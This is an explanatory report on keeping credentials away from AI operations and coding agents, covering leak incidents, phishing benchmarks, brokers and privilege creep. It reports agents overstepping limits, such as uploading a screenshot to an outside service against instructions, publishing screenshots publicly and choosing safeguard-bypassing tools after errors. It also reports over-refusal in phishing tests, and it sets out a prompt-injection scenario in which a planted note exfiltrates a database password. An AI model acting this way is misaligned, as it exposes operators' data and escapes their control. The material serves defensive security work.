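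Microsoft is piloting a filter that removes secrets from tool output before the model reads it, and Chen and colleagues recommend the same for console output. Such filters work best on keys with a recognizable format and may miss a database password that looks like an ordinary word.

In the other incident, an alert included a screenshot, and the agent had no tool for reading images. It found a free text-recognition service on the public internet, uploaded the screenshot and read the returned text. The image was only a test, but the agent would have had the same reason to upload one that showed customer data or a password. The network allowed the upload even though the agent's instructions prohibited it. Microsoft has since blocked outgoing connections by default, so a similar upload would now fail even if the model attempted it.

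Coding agents have done much the same thing on a large scale. Developers often ask for screenshots of a page before and after a change, but GitHub's command-line program could not attach images to a proposed code change. Agents instead put the screenshots in a public repository they created and linked to them from the private proposal, as Heaton explains in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* (2026). The security company Glow found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organizations, some showing customer billing records, as Markovic reported in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026).

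In 93% of the cases, the repository belonged to an employee's personal account, where the company's own checks would not find it. Heaton also points out that secret scanners search only text, not images. An operations agent that attaches a screenshot of an admin page to an incident report could expose a key in the same way.

All these agents lacked a tool. Microsoft's could not read an image and the coding agents could not attach one, so each found a substitute that sent the data outside. Besides blocking unapproved tools, operators can prevent some leaks by supplying approved ones for common tasks.

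A widely read account from November 2026 is harder to assess because it appears to come from NordLayer, a security vendor. It concerns the coding assistant that exposed live passwords after failing to find its configuration file. Udinmwen's report in TechRadar adds that the assistant read entire configuration files in ten sessions, exposing production passwords and tokens for a human resources system, and later acknowledged the leak. TechRadar filed the story under the names of NordLayer and its product AI Scout, which Udinmwen had covered in October in *Businesses can now see how employees actually use AI* (2026) as a way to monitor employees' AI tools, prompts and agents.

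NordLayer benefits if companies worry about what their agents are doing, so the account needs confirmation from the affected company or from logs. TechRadar's explanation for the repetition is reasonable, though. The agent kept no memory of earlier warnings, so it could repeat the mistake in a new session. Microsoft's agent had the opposite problem, since its memory retained a secret it should have discarded.

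### Leaks that an attacker induces

An attacker can cause the same leaks through prompt injection. In the invented shop, a stranger could write in the delivery-notes field that every fault report must include the database settings and be sent to a particular web address. The checkout program logs the note, and the agent reads it at step 2. If the model treats the note as part of its task, it sends the connection string to the stranger with an ordinary web request.

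The stranger doesn't need to know the password or have an account on the shop's servers. The attack requires an agent that reads text from outsiders, can access a secret and can send data out. The text-recognition incident shows that an agent may be able to send data out by a route nobody planned. Microsoft adds that the system carrying out a command cannot distinguish one an attacker planted from one the model invented by mistake.

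In Chen and colleagues' tests, 237 of the 437 careless skills leaked a fake credential in at least one hostile run but in no more than one of the three normal runs. Reviewing how a skill behaves in normal use would therefore miss more than half of them. Training the model to resist prompt injection is worthwhile but unreliable. Kenney and colleagues cite a benchmark by Yupei Liu and colleagues in which none of the ten defences tested was robust.

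### Phishing an agent

An attacker can also misrepresent who is asking for a password, without changing the agent's instructions. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents fall for this kind of phishing. Each agent had simple tools for opening pages, submitting forms and answering email, and made-up account details for up to 15 fictional services. Half of the main scenarios led to a phishing page and half to the genuine service. The researchers matched the two sets so that an agent could not score well by refusing everything.

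The phishing scenarios used eight warning signs, including a misspelled domain, a numeric address, a certificate warning and an unencrypted connection. In the 512 directed scenarios, the user supplied a link and asked the agent to log in. In the 256 autonomous scenarios, the user asked it only to sort an inbox. A leak meant the agent had submitted account information to the wrong destination, regardless of what it later wrote about its actions. A false refusal meant it had submitted nothing to a legitimate page.

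All seven models leaked in both settings. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, had the highest directed leak rate, 76.7%. The table gives the results for the other six.

| Model | Leaks, directed | False refusals, directed | Leaks, autonomous | False refusals, autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% |
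| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.9% | 9.4% | 20.3% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 44.3% |

The trade-off is clearest in Opus 4.8. Its leak rate fell from 31.2% in directed phishing cases to 1.8% in autonomous ones, but its false refusal rate rose from 6.6% to 88.3%. It avoided leaks in the inbox mostly by not logging in to anything, so the low leak rate is weak evidence that it can recognize a false page.

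Some of the behaviour labelled "false refusal" is reasonable, such as when an agent asked to sort the mail leaves a login request for the user to handle. The benchmark still counts this as a failure. The two settings also involve different requests, so comparing them does not show what would happen if an operator made one agent more cautious.

Ahmed and colleagues tested that separately by changing the wording of the user's request. In the directed setting, a cautious request reduced GPT-5-mini's leak rate by 50.5 percentage points compared with a neutral one, but it also reduced the model's completion rate for legitimate logins by 46.9 points. Giving the agent the official domain and telling it to compare addresses worked better. GPT-5-mini's leak rate fell from 71.9% to 22.4%, and its completion rate for legitimate logins rose by 23.4 points. Five of the seven models improved on both measures,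 probably because they had something specific to check.

The models tended to check only the name in the address. In directed cases, Opus 4.8 submitted the credentials 90.6% of the time when the domain was correct but the connection was unencrypted, compared with 9.4% when the domain was misspelled. Unencrypted connections accounted for more than a third of its directed leaks. A program that refuses to send passwords over such connections would have prevented all of these leaks without relying on the model's judgment.

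These are email and login tasks, and the benchmark contains no runbooks. An operations agent usually connects to services its operator has already configured, so it should have less reason to follow a login link from a stranger. But it reads tickets and alerts that can contain links, and Microsoft's agent started a login itself when its token expired. The rates are also specific to these seven models, and newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra have since appeared.

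A further test examined what happens after an agent avoids the phishing page. The user still had a genuine task to complete, and the agent could find the real service's address in its account records or an earlier email. Depending on the model, agents logged in at the real address without leaking anything in 0% to 27.7% of cases. Opus 4.8 never leaked anything in this test but also never completed the login. During an outage, an agent that behaved this way would protect the password but leave checkout broken until a person noticed.

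GPT-5-mini recovered in 38.1% of cases when its records contained the correct login address in full, but in only 17.3% when it had to work the address out from the domain in an old email. A runbook can easily include the full address of every service it uses, so that the agent does not have to find one in a ticket.

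## Giving an agent access without giving it the secret

An agent can't leak a password it never receives. Operators can get close to withholding every secret in five steps: give the agent its own identity, replace long-lived keys with short-lived tokens, move the remaining secrets to a credential broker, restrict outbound traffic, and remove secrets from tool output before the model reads it. A credential broker is a trusted component outside the agent's reach that authenticates requests on the agent's behalf. A company can often take the first two steps with identity systems it already runs. The other three usually require new software between the agent and the network.

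### An identity of its own

The quickest way to start using an agent is to let it log in as the engineer who set it up. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 article from NIST, the US standards agency, describes this as common and criticizes the loss of accountability. An agent on an engineer's laptop may also be able to do everything the engineer's account can. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and to be linked to the person or system that operates it.

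In the invented shop, an administrator would create an account named "checkout-restore-agent" and give it only the permissions the runbook's steps need. Kubernetes would then record each restart under that name. If the agent misbehaved, the administrator could disable its account without locking an engineer out during an outage.

Giving an agent its own account mostly adds administrative work, since somebody has to own the account, review it, and delete it when the organization retires the agent. The benefit disappears if several agents share one account, because the logs no longer show which agent took an action. A separate account also does little against theft if its credential is a permanent key in a file.

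### Proving identity without a stored password

A program that fetches its passwords from a secure store needs some way to log in to the store, and a password for that would only move the problem. Workload identity avoids this by relying on the platform that runs a program to confirm which program it is. SPIFFE is an open standard for such identities, and SPIRE is software that issues them. SPIRE works roughly as follows:

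1. An administrator registers a rule, for example that any program running under a particular Kubernetes service account is the checkout agent.
2. A SPIRE helper on each machine proves the machine's identity to a central server, often with a document that the cloud provider has signed.
3. The program asks the helper for an identity over a local connection, without sending a password.
4. The helper asks the operating system and Kubernetes which program is at the other end of the connection, and compares the answer with the registered rules.
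5. If a rule matches, the program receives a signed document that states its name and expires soon. The helper supplies a new one before then.

Other services inside the company can accept this document as proof of identity. A cloud provider or an outside company usually wants a token from an issuer it trusts, and OAuth token exchange can supply one. This extension to OAuth, standardized in 2020, lets a program trade one token for another:

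1. The harness sends the authorization server, which issues tokens, a token for the person or system on whose behalf the agent is working.
2. It can add a second token that identifies the agent.
3. It names the service it wants to call and the permissions it needs there.
4. The server verifies the tokens and checks whether its policy lets this agent act for this person at that service.
5. The server returns a new token for that service, with a new expiry time. The token can name both the person and the agent, so the service can record both.

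Token exchanges can be chained. According to Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture*, an agent may act for several parties within one task and pass work to sub-agents with permissions derived from its own. Surapani and colleagues write that in a well-designed system, authority only shrinks as it passes along such a chain. The token exchange standard doesn't guarantee this, because the authorization server sets the new token's permissions, and a carelessly written policy can grant more than the original token allowed.

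The invented runbook poses another problem because an alert, not a person, starts it at night. The first token in the exchange would have to represent the monitoring service, so the shop has to decide in advance what an alert can authorize.

Workload identity can also fail when the harness and the model's commands run in the same place. If anything running under a certain service account counts as the agent, SPIRE will issue the same identity to the harness and to a script the model just wrote. The organization also has to keep SPIRE and the authorization server running during an outage, or the agent won't be able to log in when it's needed.

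### How much a short lifetime helps

A short-lived token limits how long a thief can use a copy. If a 90-day key leaks at a random moment before it expires, it stays valid for another 45 days on average. For a 15-minute token, the average is 7.5 minutes, which is 8,640 times shorter.

The benefit may be even greater for copies in logs, memory notes and incident channels. A token in last week's log no longer works, whereas a password in the same log works until somebody changes it.

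But the factor of 8,640 compares one leaked token with one leaked key. An agent running around the clock for 90 days would use 8,640 fifteen-minute tokens. If a script printed each new token to a log, an intruder watching the log would nearly always have a valid one. At 7.5 minutes each, 8,640 leaks add up to 45 days, the same exposure as for the single long-lived key.

The gain is also lost if the agent can request new tokens freely. An intruder who takes control of the agent, or copies its refresh token, can request another access token every 15 minutes and keep access for as long as the requests succeed. If the refresh token is valid for 90 days and leaks at a random moment, the intruder's access again averages 45 days. To prevent this, the harness should make the token requests somewhere the agent can't reach, and the authorization server should issue tokens only while a runbook is in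 progress.

Even a token that nobody can renew leaves time for serious damage. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds by the founder's account, so an intruder with 7.5 minutes could repeat it many times.

NIST also recommends tokens that work only for the program they belong to. In one such scheme, DPoP, the program holds a private key and signs a short statement for each request. The service checks that the signature matches the key linked to the token, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. This helps protect tokens that end up in logs, but it helps much less against commands on the agent's own machine if they can read the private key or use another program to sign requests.

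Short token lifetimes make renewal more important. An expired token led Microsoft's agent to start its own GitHub login, and a 15-minute token will expire during any step that takes longer, such as waiting for new machines to join a cluster. Tokens therefore have to be renewed automatically, without involving the model.

### What NIST has published

No official guide yet shows companies how to combine these standards for agents. The closest is a project proposed by NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems from commercial products. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026), a draft concept paper published in February, describes the proposal. The NCCoE invited comments until 2 April.

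The paper mostly raises questions, including whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for one task, how to issue and revoke its keys, how it can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to tie its actions to a person's approval. Another question concerns least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

Booth and colleagues are considering OAuth and SPIFFE, along with OpenID Connect, which passes identity information between services, and SCIM, which creates and removes accounts across many systems. They limit the project to agents inside a company and exclude unknown agents from outside. The possible uses they list include office work, security analysis and software deployment. They don't list restoring a failed service, though software deployment is similar. The project would produce a practice guide with a working example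 and the lessons from building it.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the description of Identiverse's conference session *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST used the comments in its August article, where it warned against shared credentials, permanent keys, broad permissions and relying too heavily on human approval. It continued the series on 27 October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

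In September, NIST and the US cybersecurity agency CISA also finalized guidance on protecting tokens, one of the concept paper's planned sources. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that the guidance includes recommendations for federal agencies and cloud providers on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens. It is the most settled of the NIST publications discussed here, since the articles on agents are blog posts and the project's own resources were still being planned in August.

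### Moving credentials out of the agent's reach

Even a token that expires after 15 minutes must be kept secret until then, and some services accept only permanent keys. After Microsoft's agent logged itself in to GitHub and uploaded an image to a stranger's website, the company rebuilt the system so that the agent can use credentials without holding them.

The harness now runs in a trusted environment, while the commands and code that the model writes run in a separate virtual machine for each agent. The agent can freely read files, install packages and start programs there, but the harness's source code, policies and login machinery are on another file system. Microsoft considered containers, which are lighter, but containers on the same machine share an operating system kernel, so it chose virtual machines as the stronger boundary for code that nobody has reviewed.

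The tools inside the virtual machine still have to log in to GitHub, Azure and Kubernetes. Microsoft did not rewrite them, so they request a credential in the usual way, but they receive an opaque handle, a string that no outside service accepts. A proxy relays their outgoing traffic. If it accepts the handle, it inserts a short-lived credential into the outgoing request. The credential therefore never appears in the virtual machine's files or memory, in the tool's output, or in the model's context.

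Each handle has four limits:

- **One call.** It works only during the tool call that requested it.
- **One destination.** A handle for one GitHub repository doesn't work for another repository or for a public page on the same site.
- **One operation.** A handle for updating one branch of a repository doesn't allow the agent to administer the repository.
- **One use.** It stops working once the request has finished.

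A thief who copied a handle from a log could do almost nothing with it, because it is useless outside the proxy and has usually expired by the time anyone reads it. This restricts a thief much more than a 15-minute lifetime would, since an ordinary token can make thousands of different requests in 15 minutes.

Microsoft's agent serves whole teams, so the proxy must also check who is asking and insert only the credentials that person's role allows. Someone who is only allowed to view a service therefore can't use a colleague's authority to make the agent change it. The same roles control access to shared memory and tools.

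The proxy also has drawbacks. It can obtain every credential the agent might need, so an intruder who takes it over gains far more than one who takes over the agent. If the proxy stops working, the agent can't reach anything. The proxy normally has to decrypt the agent's requests to insert credentials, and its developers have to support each service's login method. Microsoft also found that the agent could carry out a blocked action through a channel that bypassed the check. Microsoft has closed that gap but hasn't published measurements of how well the whole design works.

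### Restarting checkout through the proxy

The invented shop could adopt the same design for step 3 of its runbook. The restart would then go like this:

1. The model outputs a command to restart checkout. The harness starts a tool call and authorizes one operation, restarting the checkout deployment.
2. The command runs in the virtual machine. The standard Kubernetes program, kubectl, asks for a token and receives a handle.
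3. kubectl sends the cluster a request to change the restart timestamp in checkout's description, with the handle in the place where a token would normally go.
4. The proxy checks that the tool call is still active, that the address belongs to the shop's cluster, that the request changes only checkout's timestamp, and that nobody has used the handle before.
5. The proxy obtains a short-lived Kubernetes token, replaces the handle with it and forwards the request.
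6. Kubernetes checks the token's permissions and restarts checkout. The proxy passes back the response and cancels the handle.

The timestamp check in step 4 is stricter than Kubernetes, where the ordinary permission to restart checkout also lets the agent replace the program. The shop would have to write the timestamp check itself, along with similar rules for every other change it wants to allow. Even a simple restart would take at least two requests and two handles, because kubectl reads a deployment's description before changing it.

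An agent that uses handles has no token to renew, so it is less likely to have a login fail and then look for another credential. However, Checkout's configuration still contains a password.

### A test of a credential vault

Kenney and colleagues tested a similar broker, Corvic Security Vault. An agent's code chooses a connector, which is the vault's record of an outside service, and the vault adds the credential to requests for that service's address. On 27 September 2026, the researchers ran two experiments in the product's Python environment, one with a connector for GitHub and one with a connector for FRED, an economic data service run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Before starting, they recorded the result they expected from each probe.

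In the test of the GitHub connector, code that contained no credential queried GitHub for the logged-in account. GitHub returned an account, so the vault must have authenticated the request. This control was necessary because a machine with no network connection would pass most of the other tests.

The researchers then looked for the credentials and found no secrets in 20 environment variables or 12 common file locations. Three websites that send back whatever they receive returned no credential. OpenAI's service rejected requests because they carried no authentication, which suggests that the vault had not attached the GitHub credential to them. Requests to the local addresses that provide cloud keys timed out. All 16 probes had the expected security result.

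The FRED connector failed without leaking anything. FRED requires its key in the web address, but someone had configured the vault to put it in a request header, so FRED returned a missing-key error. The researchers scored this failure separately from the 16 security probes. In the invented shop, the same mistake in the Kubernetes connector would leave checkout down until a person corrected it, so it would be wise to test every connector before an outage.

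These results are encouraging, but Kenney and colleagues built the product they were testing, and 16 probes is a small sample. They did not test redirects, in which an approved service directs the caller to repeat a request at another address, possibly with the credential attached. They also did not check how the vault encrypts its stored keys. An agent that kept trying for hours might find weaknesses that a fixed list of probes would miss.

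They also scored the risk of eight threats before and after adding the vault. Each score is likelihood times impact, both rated from 1 to 5, so the maximum is 25.

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Someone pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Prompt injection through material the agent reads | 25 | 12 |
| The agent sends a credential to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
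| The agent finds a credential on its machine | 20 | 4 |
| A connector has too many permissions | 20 | 15 |
| A thief reuses a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Logs or error messages reveal a secret | 16 | 8 |
| Someone configures a connector wrongly | 9 | 6 |

The scores are the researchers' judgments, and the researchers have an interest in showing large improvements. That makes the small change they report for an over-privileged connector, from 20 to 15, more credible. Hiding a key does not reduce what it permits. If a vault had held PocketOS's account-wide token and added it to every request to Railway, it would have forwarded the deletion just as it would a harmless change to a web domain. Microsoft's handles could have stopped the deletion only if the rules for that task had excluded deleting volumes.

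### Restricting outbound traffic

A broker protects only the credentials it holds, so an agent can still send out anything else it has read, including passwords from configuration files. The usual defence is to block all outgoing connections except those on an approved list, and to enforce the block at a point the agent can't change. In the invented shop, the virtual machine would need to reach the Kubernetes cluster, the cloud provider, the monitoring service, the log store and the chat service. It would not need to reach the model provider, because the harness makes those calls from outside the virtual machine.

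With this restriction, the agent can't look up an unfamiliar error message on the web or download a diagnostic tool unless someone has approved the site. The list also goes out of date. If the shop moves checkout to a new cluster and forgets to add the address, the agent will get stuck at step 2.

An approved list of destinations also leaves some routes open, because the agent often needs to reach the same places a thief would send a stolen credential, as Microsoft points out. GitHub, for example, hosts both the company's repositories and everyone else's. A handle that works for only one repository prevents the agent from using its own access to publish elsewhere on the site.

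But an attacker could put their own GitHub key into text the agent reads, with instructions to use it. The agent would then log in as the attacker, at an approved address, without needing a handle. To prevent this, the proxy should also reject any request that carries a credential the proxy did not supply.

The incident channel is harder to protect because the agent has a good reason to post there. A rule that only restricts destinations would allow a useful summary even if it quoted the database password. The proxy would have to examine the message, or the password would have to be removed before the agent wrote the message.

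### Removing secrets from tool output

A legitimate command can return a password as data, as when the invented agent prints checkout's configuration at step 2. Handles don't prevent this, because the password is in the shop's own settings. The filter Microsoft is piloting is meant for such cases.

A filter can search for the formats of well-known keys. It can also search for the exact values the broker holds, which would catch even passwords with no recognizable format. Both methods can miss a secret written in another form. Kubernetes, for instance, displays its stored secrets in base64, a way of writing data in ordinary characters, so the filter has to recognize the encoded version too. A script that prints a password backwards or one letter per line would probably get past both methods.

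Filters also remove things the agent needs. Program versions often have long, random-looking identifiers that resemble keys. If the filter deletes the identifier of the release that checkout is running, the agent may not be able to tell that a new release caused the fault. The shop would need to test the filter on output from real incidents and replace each secret with a label such as "database password removed", so the agent could still report that the configuration contains a password and where it is.

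If the harness filters only the copy sent to the model, the password still ends up in the trace log. Kenney and colleagues recommend removing login headers, cookies, signed links and secrets in web addresses from logs, while keeping the connector's name and the decision to allow or refuse the request. FRED, for example, includes its key in the web address, and web servers and proxies commonly log addresses in full.

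Filtering still leaves the raw secret inside the virtual machine. A script could read the password from the configuration and connect to the database without printing anything for the filter to remove. The outbound restrictions would block the connection only if the database was not on the approved list. If the shop knows about a password, it would be better to move it out of the settings file and into a separate Kubernetes secret that checkout can read but the agent's account cannot. The filter would then only have to catch passwords that people had forgotten were in the file.

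## How an agent's privileges accumulate

Hiding an agent's keys in a broker doesn't limit the permissions those keys grant, and the permissions tend to accumulate. People usually add them one at a time, for good reasons, and seldom have a pressing reason to remove any.

### How permissions build up between runs

Agents most commonly accumulate privileges because they work well. An agent that restores checkout reliably gets a second runbook and then a third, and adding permissions to its existing account is less work than creating and maintaining another. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) point out in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* that a set of permissions large enough for every task an agent supports will often exceed what any one task needs. For instance, an agent with a runbook for clearing disk space needs permission to delete old logs. If it uses the same account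 to investigate a checkout failure, it can also delete logs that the investigation needs as evidence.

Agents also gain permissions during emergencies. For example, if an agent can't restart a cache during an outage, the on-call engineer may grant it permission to do so. Removing the permission afterward has no deadline and might break the next run, while leaving it in place causes no visible trouble. Permission lists rarely record why someone granted a permission, so a reviewer six months later can see that the agent is allowed to restart the cache, but not whether any runbook depends on it.

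That missing history also makes leftover emergency grants hard to count. Indirect evidence suggests that companies are slow to withdraw access in general. Microsoft (2023) reports that more than 60% of identities with permissions to cloud resources were completely inactive. Among workload identities, which belong to programs, 80% were inactive.

Some permissions, like those of the PocketOS token, are too broad from the start because the service offers nothing narrower or the narrower option is inconvenient. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant that uses an older type of GitHub token with the `repo` scope. In every repository its user can access, the token lets the assistant use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write.

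To summarize the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs two read-only tools. In the paper's worked example, the user has 50 repositories, so the assistant needs two of roughly 2,000 combinations of tool and repository. GitHub offers a read-only token limited to a single repository. But the user's next task may be to fix a failing build, which involves writing code, so the user may be tempted to choose one token that covers both tasks.

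An agent can also gain abilities without any change to its account. A careful company reviews an MCP server's tools before connecting it, but Microsoft found that a server could silently expand what it offered afterward and that the protocol had no way to detect the change. If the server holds a broad token, its developer can add a tool that deletes deployments beside the one that restarts them, and the company's permission records will not change. Microsoft has since closed this gap in its own system.

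A server can also change what an existing tool does. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a compromised email server, Postmark MCP, added a hidden recipient to outgoing messages. An attacker received copies for an extended period before anyone noticed. A review of the agents' permissions would have shown only the intended permission to send email.

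Sharing an agent combines the access of everyone who uses it. If a team shares one agent and one set of credentials, those credentials have to cover the most powerful member's work. The agent then becomes a confused deputy, because everyone else can act through it with access they don't have themselves. Microsoft also describes a slower route, in which a user with few permissions changes the agent's shared memory or skills and so affects a later session with an administrator. In the invented shop, a trainee might tell the agent that a certain checkout alert is always harmless. Weeks later, the agent could recall this while helping an administrator decide which alerts to switch off.

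### Power over other people's access

Even a complete list of an agent's permissions can understate its power. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, observes that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still have authority to approve someone else's access to it. Suppose the invented shop lets its agent approve engineers' requests for temporary database access, so that nobody has to wait during an outage. The agent cannot read the customer table, and its permission list contains only a minor-looking entry for approving requests. But it can give access to the table to anyone who persuades it, perhaps with a sentence planted in a support ticket.

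An agent can also influence whether its access requests are approved if the approver is a second agent that reads the first agent's incident notes before deciding. Parisel therefore defines an agent's "effective autonomy" as its own actions plus those of every agent it can influence, directly or through others. One agent can influence another if it writes something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages.

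In a large company, this could link almost every agent to every other, so Parisel keeps only the links that span distant or sensitive parts of the organization. The distance between two actions is 2^−(2D+1), multiplied by a sensitivity factor from 1 to 2. D is the depth, in the company's hierarchy, of the smallest unit that contains the resources both actions affect. Before the sensitivity factor, the distance is 1/128 if the resources are in the same third-level division and 1/2 if they share only the company itself (D = 0). Parisel keeps a link if the largest distance between the actions it connects reaches a threshold the company has chosen.

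Parisel demonstrates the method on a made-up company and reports no measurements from a real one. The method is deliberately cautious, since a link means only that one agent could influence another, not that it controls it. The point about approval does not depend on the formula, though. Anyone reviewing an agent's permissions should check both what the agent can reach and whose access it can change.

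### When each call is allowed but the sequence is not

Privileges can also accumulate within a single run. Chu defines semantic privilege escalation as a sequence of tool calls that are each authorized but whose combined effect exceeds the intended scope of authorization. It requires no software flaw or stolen credential. Access controls usually evaluate each call separately, so they allow the whole sequence.

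The invented shop could run into this after adding a few runbooks. One lets the agent take a snapshot of the checkout database as a backup. Another lets it start a test server from a snapshot, and a third lets it open test servers to the engineering network so that developers can debug them. During an outage, the agent does all three to test a fix on realistic data. Every engineer can now read a full copy of the customers' orders, although they still can't access the production database. Each call was within the agent's permissions, but nobody had authorized it to share customer data with the whole department.

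*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which counts any action outside the minimal set needed for the user's request as an escalation. If restoring checkout doesn't require a snapshot, the agent has already escalated at the first call. This definition would catch the problem sooner, but someone has to know the minimal set, which is difficult when the model chooses each step from evidence it has just read. Chu's definition avoids that difficulty but depends on an intended scope that few runbooks spell out.

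*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in 22 of 60 runs, an agent running on an openly available model combined permitted actions in a way that went beyond the user's consent. A guard that checked only whether actions fitted the user's intent made no measurable difference, but one that took account of how the actions combined eliminated the failures. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every kind of failure the researchers tried, so the rate depends on the model.

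The researchers also prove that a monitor cannot detect some violations if it examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm. Their example is a scheduling assistant that is allowed to reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. If the assistant offers Tuesday when the user's other appointment is an ordinary meeting and Thursday when it is a confidential interview, the choice of day leaks the type of appointment. The user is free on both days, so neither offer is wrong by itself, and the leak can be detected only by comparing runs. None of the six guardrail systems the researchers surveyed does this.

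The snapshot example is easier to catch, because all the evidence is in one run. A monitor would have to keep a record that the test server contains customer data and use it when the agent later opens the server to the network. Checking only the delegation may not be enough. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) reports a case with no attacker, in a competition between several agents, where a monitor for delegated authority missed harm done through an action it allowed.

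### How much surplus permission there is

Parkinson and colleagues cite Microsoft's 2023 finding that identities across several cloud providers used only 1% of the permissions granted to them. This figure is easy to misread because so many permissions exist. According to Microsoft's *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, administrators could grant more than 40,000 permissions, over half of them high-risk. More than half of the identities had full access, and an account with all 40,000 permissions would have to use 400 of them to reach 1%.

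The inactive accounts also lower the figure. If 1% is a simple average over all identities and more than 60% of them used none of their permissions, the active ones must have used at least 2.5% of theirs on average. Microsoft also had a commercial interest in the result. Its announcement, *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks report now published* (2023), recommends the company's own product for managing permissions.

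Dark Reading's *Cloud apps still demand way more privileges than they use* reports that Permiso, another security company, put usage at 5.3% of permissions across users and roles in 2022. That is about five times Microsoft's figure, so neither figure can be assumed to hold generally, but in both cases accounts left the great majority of their permissions unused.

The second measurement Parkinson and colleagues cite comes from *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022), which classed 99.8% of about 447,000 GitHub workflows as over-privileged. Workflows are scripts that build, test and release software automatically. They resemble automated runbooks, so the finding is more relevant here than a survey of all cloud accounts. However, the rate is so close to 100% mostly because of a default setting. At the time, a workflow that specified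 no permissions commonly received a token that could both read and write, and most developers had little reason to change it.

Neither figure covers AI agents separately or measures privilege creep directly. Both are snapshots, so they don't show whether an account gained its excess permissions over several years or had them from the first day. They do show that excess permissions are normal in the systems companies are now connecting agents to.

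### What agents do with permissions they don't need

An extra permission is harmless until someone or something uses it. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use more power than a task requires. Each of their 544 simulated scenarios had six tools that could all complete the task. Three were ordinary, and three had broader access or bypassed safeguards. In one, the user wants to change an employee's manager. An ordinary tool makes the change through the normal personnel system, while a more powerful one writes directly to the employee database and skips the checks.

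The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, such as a service down for maintenance. A choice counted as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool while at least one ordinary tool remained untried. Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Of the eight categories, infrastructure work is the closest to runbooks, and it was the worst or second-worst for eight of the models.

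Most over-privileged choices followed a failure. GPT-5.2 made such a choice in 53 scenarios. It chose the powerful tool first in five of them, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. This behaviour is riskier during an outage, when temporary errors are widespread.

General safety training did not reliably reduce over-privileged tool choices. After one small Qwen model was trained to refuse harmful requests, its refusal rate rose from 21.6% to 85.8%, but its rate of over-privileged choices also rose, from 50.4% to 60.7%. A request to change an employee's manager, for example, is legitimate, so learning to refuse harmful requests gives a model little guidance on which tool to use for it.

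In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in October with eight models, seven of them from the original study. They also counted every scenario in which an agent used a powerful tool at any point, even after trying all three ordinary ones.

| Model | Over-privileged choice, original study | Over-privileged choice, repeat | Powerful tool at any point, repeat |
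|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 16.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 56.6% | 70.4% |

The five larger models ranked in the same order both times, but Llama's rate fell from 55.9% to 12.9%. The two teams ran the models differently, and in the repeat Llama often responded to an error by calling a tool that did not exist. A single rate from this benchmark therefore isn't very dependable.

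The last column may matter more to an operator. Kimi looks fairly restrained by the original measure, yet it used a powerful tool in 87.3% of scenarios, usually after each ordinary tool had failed once. A second call to any ordinary tool would have succeeded. That information wasn't available to Kimi, but retrying after a maintenance error is an obvious step. Without the simulated failures, Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in only 8.1% of scenarios.

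Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate but completed 19.9% of the tasks. It typically tried each ordinary tool once, reported the three errors and stopped. In the invented shop, an agent like this would not use its surplus permissions, but it would not restore checkout either.

The tools were simulated, each run lasted at most five turns, and newer versions of most of these models now exist. The scenarios also guaranteed that an ordinary tool would work, whereas in a real outage that tool may itself have failed. Even so, the results are a reason to remove surplus permissions rather than assume the agent will ignore them. They also make reviews based on usage logs less reliable, because a permission can look necessary when the agent has only used an administrator's tool for an ordinary job.

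### Sixty permissions in the invented shop

Suppose a shop's agent starts with 12 permissions for restoring checkout, where each permission allows one operation on one resource. Over two years, the shop gives it four more runbooks that need 9 permissions each, and engineers add 4 permissions in each of three emergencies. None of the permissions overlap. The shop then retires two of the added runbooks, but nobody changes the agent's account.

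| Reason for the permissions | Granted | Still needed by some runbook |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout runbook | 12 | 12 |
| Four added runbooks, 9 each | 36 | 18 |
| Three emergencies, 4 each | 12 | 0 |
| Total | 60 | 30 |

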